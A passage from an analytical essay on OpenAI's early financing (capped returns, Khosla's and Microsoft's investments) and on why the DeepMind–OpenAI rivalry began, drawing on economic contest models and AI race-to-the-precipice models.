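|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $50 million | $50 million | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | Nothing |
| $200 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |

The cap therefore made no difference to Khosla's firm until OpenAI had paid out $100 billion. If OpenAI became a very successful company but did not build AGI, its first investors would do as well as they would have in any other startup. OpenAI defended the cap by arguing that AGI would be worth far more than the company owed them, so most of the value would still go to the nonprofit. The cap was a serious limit only for people who expected AGI.

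Musk testified that the capped investments of 2019 and 2021 had not troubled him, according to the California news site Piedmont Exedra. He added that if a cap is "super high", the company is "really a for-profit at that point", Fortune (2026) reported. When OpenAI sent him its announcement in 2019, he did not object to the cap and asked only that the announcement say he had no financial interest in the company. The capped structure lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with a more conventional for-profit.

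Khosla told Lazarus that this was twice as large as any other first investment he had made in 40 years. He sent his own investors a letter of apology, saying he knew how "foolhardy" the deal looked. He has since made a great deal of money from it, so he has a reason to emphasize its boldness, but the letter suggests that investors were not yet competing to finance AGI laboratories. One of his reasons for investing was that Google and Baidu were racing ahead and he did not want Chinese AI to dominate the West. His $50 million was slightly more than all the donations OpenAI received in 2018.

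### Microsoft's billion

On July 22, 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) said that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider and that the two companies would develop supercomputing technology together. Microsoft also became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology, except for AGI. Microsoft (2019) presented the deal as a way to extend what Azure, its cloud service, could do with large AI systems.

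Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake. Microsoft was also entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not yet taken it. OpenAI would not disclose the cap on Microsoft's returns. Kahn pointed out that some of the cash would probably go back to Microsoft as payment for cloud services, so the investment would also bring Azure a large customer. Kahn described the original $1 billion pledge as an endowment OpenAI already had, which suggests that outsiders still did not know how little of the money had arrived.

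| | OpenAI in 2018 | OpenAI after July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Donations | Investors |
| Amount | $49.9 million in the year | $1 billion from Microsoft, plus the first round |
| What funders could expect | No financial return | A limited return |
| Compute | Google's cloud and its own machines | Microsoft as exclusive cloud provider |
| Shares for staff | Only in other companies | Shares in OpenAI, with limited returns |
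| Control | Nonprofit board | Nonprofit board |
| Stated aim | AGI that benefits all of humanity | AGI that benefits all of humanity |

Microsoft's investment was more than seven times what donors had given since 2015. It would have funded OpenAI for 19 years at its 2018 rate of spending, but DeepMind for only about 13 months at its 2019 rate. It was a tenth of what Sutskever had thought AGI might cost, and well short of the billions a year that Musk had demanded.

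OpenAI kept its stated aim but dropped its 2015 promise to work without needing to earn a financial return. It now had investors who could expect a return, though it tried to limit their influence on its research. In March it had said its day-to-day work was not changing, and in July Brockman wrote that it would license some of its technology to cover its costs. He acknowledged that building a product was the most obvious way to cover them, but said it "would mean changing our focus".

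## Did the rivalry arise without abundant capital, and what else could explain it?

OpenAI's founders decided to compete with Google years before investors were offering large sums for AGI, so abundant investor capital cannot explain how the rivalry began. But Musk, one of the founders, was a billionaire, and DeepMind belonged to one of the most profitable companies in the world. Belief in AGI and distrust of Google best explain why the founders wanted their own laboratory. They could afford one because a small team could still do leading research in 2015.

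### A small chance at a very large prize

Anyone who thinks the first AGI will give its owner decisive power has a reason to compete, even against a much richer rival. Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys economic models of such contests, in which competitors spend money to win a prize and the losers don't get their money back. In the simplest version, each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) calls this a Tullock lottery and contrasts it with contests that the biggest spender always wins.

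Suppose an entrant spends x, its established rival spends y, and the winner gets a prize worth V. The entrant's average gain is its chance of winning times the prize, minus what it spends:

V × x ÷ (x + y) − x

The entrant gains on average whenever the prize, V, is worth more than the two sides' combined spending, x + y. If the entrant spends $30 million against a rival's $250 million, its chance of winning is 30 ÷ 280, or about 11 percent, and it gains on average if the prize is worth more than $280 million. Google had paid more than twice that for DeepMind in 2014. For someone who expected AGI to transform the world economy, entering was an easy decision.

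The figures are illustrative. OpenAI did spend about $30 million in 2017, but the $250 million for DeepMind is a round number between its 2016 and 2017 spending. With the actual 2017 amounts, the chance falls to 6 percent and the prize has to exceed about $460 million, which would hardly have deterred the founders.

The contest model explains less well how much they spent. If the prize is worth V and a rival spends y, the most profitable amount to spend is √(V × y) − y. For a prize of $10 billion and a rival spending $250 million, this is about $1.3 billion. Spending only $30 million would be the best choice if the prize were worth about $314 million, far less than the founders thought AGI was worth. So either they couldn't raise as much as their beliefs implied they should spend, or, as Brockman wrote in his journal in late 2017, they could not yet have put the money to use. Google could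 have afforded to spend billions and didn't, which suggests its leaders did not see AGI as a decisive prize.

Several things are missing from this contest. One is that money may count for more or less than its share. Corchón covers versions in which each side's spending is raised to a power before the shares are worked out, and the result depends heavily on that power:

| Power | Effect of money | Entrant's chance | Prize must exceed |
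|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Extra money helps less and less | 26% | $117 million |
| 1 | Chance equals share of spending | 11% | $280 million |
| 2 | The bigger spender has an outsized advantage | 1.4% | $2.1 billion |

Sutskever's 2017 argument about large experiments was, in effect, that spending had come to matter more to a lab's success. When OpenAI entered the contest, good ideas could make up for a small budget, but this became less and less true.

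The contest model also assumes that one of the two laboratories will build AGI. If the chance that either would do so were 10 percent, the prize would have to exceed $2.8 billion. The model treats spending as a single payment and leaves out other laboratories and the possibility of a disaster that destroys the prize. A nonprofit would not have kept the prize as profit, so V, the value of the prize, has to stand for whatever the founders hoped to achieve or prevent.

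People may also overestimate their chances. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) models contestants who judge their rivals correctly but overrate the effect of their own effort. If the entrant thinks its dollars are three times as effective as they are, it estimates a 26 percent chance of winning and enters if the prize is worth more than $113 million. On launch day, Musk told OpenAI's staff that they were outgunned, then said, "I like the odds." He was encouraging new recruits, so the remark may not reflect an actual estimate of their chances.

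*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which firms build AGI as fast as possible even though their risk-adjusted expected return is negative. Because the winner takes nearly everything, a firm that waits gives up almost all it could have gained. Sharing enough of the winner's gains would remove this pressure. By that reasoning, a believable promise from Google to share AGI's benefits might have weakened the case for OpenAI. The closest thing to such a promise was DeepMind's ethics board.

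The main problem with belief as an explanation for the rivalry is that someone convinced that AGI would be decisive could have joined DeepMind, which was ahead and needed researchers. OpenAI's founders must also have cared a great deal about who won.

### Racing to the precipice

A model from before the rivalry includes this concern. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked how much safety teams would sacrifice to be first. The three published it through Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in October 2013, three months before Google bought DeepMind. They assume the following:

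- Several teams (n of them) compete to build the first AI. Each has an ability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
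- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is the teams' "enmity". At 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A high μ means that ability matters much more than cutting corners.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has made a disaster slightly more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

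s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this is 1 or more, every team is completely safe. Otherwise, safety falls as enmity or the number of teams increases. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and with many rivals it probably won't.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows only its own ability, and when every team knows the abilities of all the teams. The table applies their formulas with μ set at 2, which means the largest possible difference in ability counts twice as much as dropping all precautions.

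| Chance of disaster | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone knows every team's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or their rivals' abilities. A leader who can see a rival close behind has to drop precautions to stay ahead, and a team that knows it is weak has little chance unless it takes risks. Adding more teams usually increases the danger too, except when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

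In the model, belief and enmity are enough to produce a dangerous race. But it cannot establish that they were enough in 2015, because its teams spend no money and their number is fixed from the start. It also leaves out what OpenAI's founders said they feared most. Teams may dislike a rival's success, but in the model a safe AI controlled by one company harms no one else.

Its result about information depends on each team choosing its safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms speed up or pause whenever they like, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Hidden progress then makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), covers firms that stop for good. A team that can respond to its rival has some reason to stop when it sees the other stop,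 but if each learns of the other's stop too slowly, both may carry on until there is a disaster.

This second kind of model fits DeepMind and OpenAI better, because they could follow each other's published work for years. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also finds that both firms race when the risk of disaster is low, and game-playing programs carried very little risk. Two laboratories working as hard as they could between 2016 and 2018 would look much the same whether they were racing or just pleased with their results.

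*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much of a race comes from competition for the prize. In its model, three laboratories pass through the last stage of AI development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. They move faster both because they compete for the prize and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Competition for the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the extra risk from racing if full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 44 percent if it carries a 25 percent chance. These shares depend partly on an assumption, because Gan set the strength of the competition to make the laboratories race at an assumed speed.

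Gan also finds that if every laboratory published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. That is a better argument for OpenAI's early promises of openness than the founders made in 2015. But the argument holds only if every laboratory publishes everything, and within a month of the launch Sutskever had told his co-founders that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to AGI.

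### Money from Google and Musk

Perhaps capital was abundant all along, with Google and Musk playing the role in 2015 that thousands of investors played after ChatGPT. Google's profits paid for DeepMind, and Axios credits that money with letting DeepMind's scientists do open-ended research without worrying much about revenue. At OpenAI, Musk had promised to cover whatever other donors did not. A promise like that can let a laboratory make long-term plans and reassure nervous recruits, even if most of the money never arrives.

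This argument is convincing for DeepMind, which could not have kept up its spending for more than a few months on what it had raised before the sale. It is less convincing for OpenAI, because its founders were aiming for $100 million and already sending offer letters to researchers when Musk suggested announcing $1 billion. Musk then paid only a small part of what he had promised, and OpenAI went on competing.

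OpenAI did need wealthy supporters. The sum of $100 million is a great deal of money, and Altman wrote to Musk partly because Musk was rich. But OpenAI needed tens of millions of dollars from a few people who expected nothing back, and by 2015 such people had existed for decades.

Google's wealth also helped cause the rivalry by frightening people who had much less money. In the simple contest, a richer rival is a reason to stay out because it lowers the entrant's chance of winning, but OpenAI's founders took Google's resources as a reason to enter. That makes sense if they thought Google's spending would bring about AGI and that someone besides Google had to be developing it too.

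### Distrust and ambition

The same few people appear at every stage of the rivalry. Musk invested in DeepMind, tried and failed to buy it, co-founded OpenAI and later owned xAI. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. The political scientist Yascha Mounk raised this pattern when he interviewed Mallaby, saying that OpenAI began as the safe laboratory and Anthropic then split off from it. In each case the founders knew the existing laboratory well and thought AGI would be safer with them. A few determined people can start a rivalry this way without an investment boom.

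Musk's statements fit this explanation rather well. In April 2016, after the *New York Times* asked him to respond to criticism from Zuckerberg, he wrote to his aide that AI's power should be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why they had created OpenAI. Seventeen months later he asked for initial control of a for-profit OpenAI, and he has since merged xAI into a conglomerate worth about a trillion dollars. He may have objected more to Google controlling AI than to corporate control in general.

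Hassabis was ambitious too. Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is "so consumed with winning the race" and with being the one who brings AI to the world that it distorts DeepMind's mission. Mallaby added that successful founders are often like this. That makes it hard to explain the rivalry by ambition, because Silicon Valley had thousands of ambitious people in 2015 and almost none of them started an AGI laboratory.

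Distrust is a better explanation, because it accounts for why the founders didn't simply help DeepMind. It is the "enmity" in Armstrong's model, without which a team gains nothing from winning instead of its rival. But the distrust need not have been personal. Altman suggested the laboratory, and no released document shows that he had a grudge against Page or Hassabis. Sutskever had worked happily enough at Google and turned down millions of dollars a year when he left. Musk did have personal quarrels, and his feelings may explain why he in particular paid for the first two years. But they don't explain why the others stayed after he left in February 2018, or why OpenAI kept competing and soon raised far more money than he had ever given it.

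### When entry was cheap

According to Sutskever, a university could run experiments as large as Google's until about 2017. Three of the eight breakthroughs on Brockman's 2018 list came from universities. In such a field, a few excellent researchers with modest funding can form a rival that worries one of the richest companies in the world.

Low costs would also have made it hard to prevent a rivalry. In the LessWrong discussion *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, one commenter pointed out that countries have managed some cooperation over nuclear weapons and carbon emissions, but thought cooperation on AI would be much harder because the capital costs were so low, the advantage to the winner was so large and the technology was moving so fast.

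Low entry costs made the rivalry possible but don't explain why it started, because entry was cheap for everyone, including hundreds of university groups that never tried to build AGI. The low costs were also mainly for equipment, since good researchers were expensive unless they cared enough about the mission to accept lower pay.

The low cost of entering the field explains the rivalry's timing better than anything else. Belief in AGI was decades old, and quarrels among rich people were nothing new. The period from 2012 to 2017 was different because neural networks worked and the leading experiments were still affordable. If Altman had written his email in 2019, he would have needed something like Microsoft's $1 billion investment before hiring anybody.

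### Belief without money, and money without belief

Two other organisations help to separate belief in AGI from the means to pursue it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had the belief. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), and has spent more than two decades warning that powerful AI could kill everyone. MIRI was a small charity funded by donations. DeepMind's founders reached Thiel through its Singularity Summit, but MIRI never built a leading AI system.

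This suggests that belief is not enough without money, but MIRI is an awkward test. It originally hoped to build AI, but Yudkowsky came to think that building it too soon would be fatal. TIME reports that in April 2022 he put humanity's chance of survival at zero. With a billion dollars, MIRI might well have hired more mathematicians and still refused to race.

DeepMind before its sale to Google is a better test of what belief in AGI could achieve with limited money, because its founders did want to build AGI. They made a lot of progress before they had to find a rich owner.

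Facebook had money but much less belief in AI's importance. Sutskever estimated that its AI laboratory had at least 25 times as many GPUs as OpenAI in 2017. Hassabis had found Zuckerberg unconvinced that AI was especially important, and Zuckerberg's public remarks in 2016 suggest the same. He called Musk's fears "hysterical" and said that machines would always be subservient, not "superhuman", unless people really messed something up. LeCun, who led the laboratory, was interested in human-level AI as a scientific goal, but Facebook did not treat it as a contest that someone would soon win.

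| Organisation | Expected AGI to be decisive? | Money | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Yes, and probably fatal | Little | Theoretical research and warnings |
| DeepMind before 2014 | Yes | About $50 million from investors | Strong early results, then sale to Google |
| Facebook's AI laboratory | Not in the near future | Plenty | Leading research and products, but no rush to AGI |
| OpenAI, 2015 to 2018 | Yes | $97 million in donations | Rivalry with DeepMind, then a search for investors |

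Facebook competed hard with both laboratories for staff, yet OpenAI's founders rarely mentioned it when they worried about who would build AGI. They feared a rival with both Google's money and Hassabis's goal of building it. In 2025 Zuckerberg set up a laboratory at Facebook, by then called Meta, to pursue superintelligence and paid enormous sums to staff it. The company had been rich all along, so a change of belief probably explains much of this new effort, though ChatGPT had also given it a commercial reason to hurry.

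Belief seems to have determined what a laboratory aimed for, and money seems to have determined how long it could keep going. Four cases are too few to establish this, and belief and money were not really separate, because a few very rich people who held the belief could supply the capital themselves. Tallinn and Musk put money into DeepMind because they took AGI seriously, and most of OpenAI's donors presumably took it seriously too.

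### Was a race inevitable?

Mallaby leans towards thinking that the rivalry was inevitable. Several large companies were already competing for the same researchers, and attempts to restrain the companies kept failing. The Wire's review of Mallaby's book lists some of these attempts, including DeepMind's independent panel on its health work and OpenAI's nonprofit board. The review says that by 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had made the race "genuinely multipolar and therefore essentially ungovernable". Hassabis had given up on formal safeguards and hoped only to be present when people made the important decisions.

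Yet Mallaby also writes that "a remarkably small number of people" are willing this new intelligence into the world, in a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. One reviewer of the biography concludes that different choices by two or three of them would have changed the result. The reviewer finds that Mallaby's own evidence points to Altman and Musk as having started the race, for reasons unrelated to China, and cites nuclear treaties as proof that bitter enemies can cooperate. Those treaties are a limited precedent, because inspectors can count missiles but nobody could have counted the groups capable of AI research in 2015. The nuclear powers also signed their treaties only after years of racing.

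Yudkowsky has been much harsher, writing on Twitter that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival" by ruining a new spirit of cooperation. Scott Alexander (2023) wrote in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that people worried about AI in the early 2010s wanted above all to avoid a race, so they planned to leave DeepMind alone to go slowly and get everything right. In his view, Musk's new laboratory "murdered that plan". He also doubted that anyone gains from being ahead, because DeepMind had lost its lead to OpenAI and others had caught up with OpenAI within months. He concluded that the competition had mostly given safety researchers less time.

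Alexander complained that OpenAI had never properly explained why it did this. Emails released since 2024 do explain it, whether or not the reasons are good. Two books from 2025 also emphasize the role of individuals. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* treats OpenAI's pursuit of ever larger systems as a choice by its leaders that the field did not have to follow. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, gives a large role to his ambition and his gift for persuading people to back him.

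Some replies to Yudkowsky in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* questioned whether there had been much cooperation for OpenAI to ruin. One commenter doubted that laboratories would have cooperated over the following six years even if OpenAI had never existed. Another blamed OpenAI for turning one leading AGI laboratory into two, but conceded that more would probably have appeared anyway. That commenter accused OpenAI of making things happen sooner by publishing results that attracted competitors and investors, which is a more careful accusation than Yudkowsky's and easier to defend.

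OpenAI's founders argued that control of AGI by one company was the greater danger, and that many AIs of similar ability would restrain one another. Alexander mocked this sort of reasoning in *Should AI Be Open?* He imagined a world so afraid of one country monopolising atomic weapons that its leaders post instructions for building a bomb to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are in ruins. The parable is a good argument against publishing everything but a weaker one against founding a second laboratory, since two countries with nuclear weapons did deter each other, though at considerable risk.

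If Google's managers would have used AGI well, a competitor added danger and brought little benefit. But a competitor might have been worth a somewhat higher risk of an accident if they would have used AGI to gain lasting power over everyone else. Nobody could know in 2015 which they would do, and OpenAI's founders assumed the worse case after hearing Page's opinions about machines replacing people. They could have tested that assumption by pressing for stronger outside control of DeepMind. Musk attended one meeting of DeepMind's ethics board, but he had already agreed to start a rival.

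Some competition over AI was close to inevitable by 2015, because Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had commercial reasons to compete. But the founding of a second laboratory devoted to AGI that year depended on Altman's email and Musk's reply, and nobody else is known to have been planning one on that scale.

Even then, DeepMind carried on much as before until ChatGPT. According to the same review of Mallaby's book, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. It seems OpenAI could easily have waited, but Anthropic had built a similar product, so the public might still have had a chatbot from someone else within a year or so.
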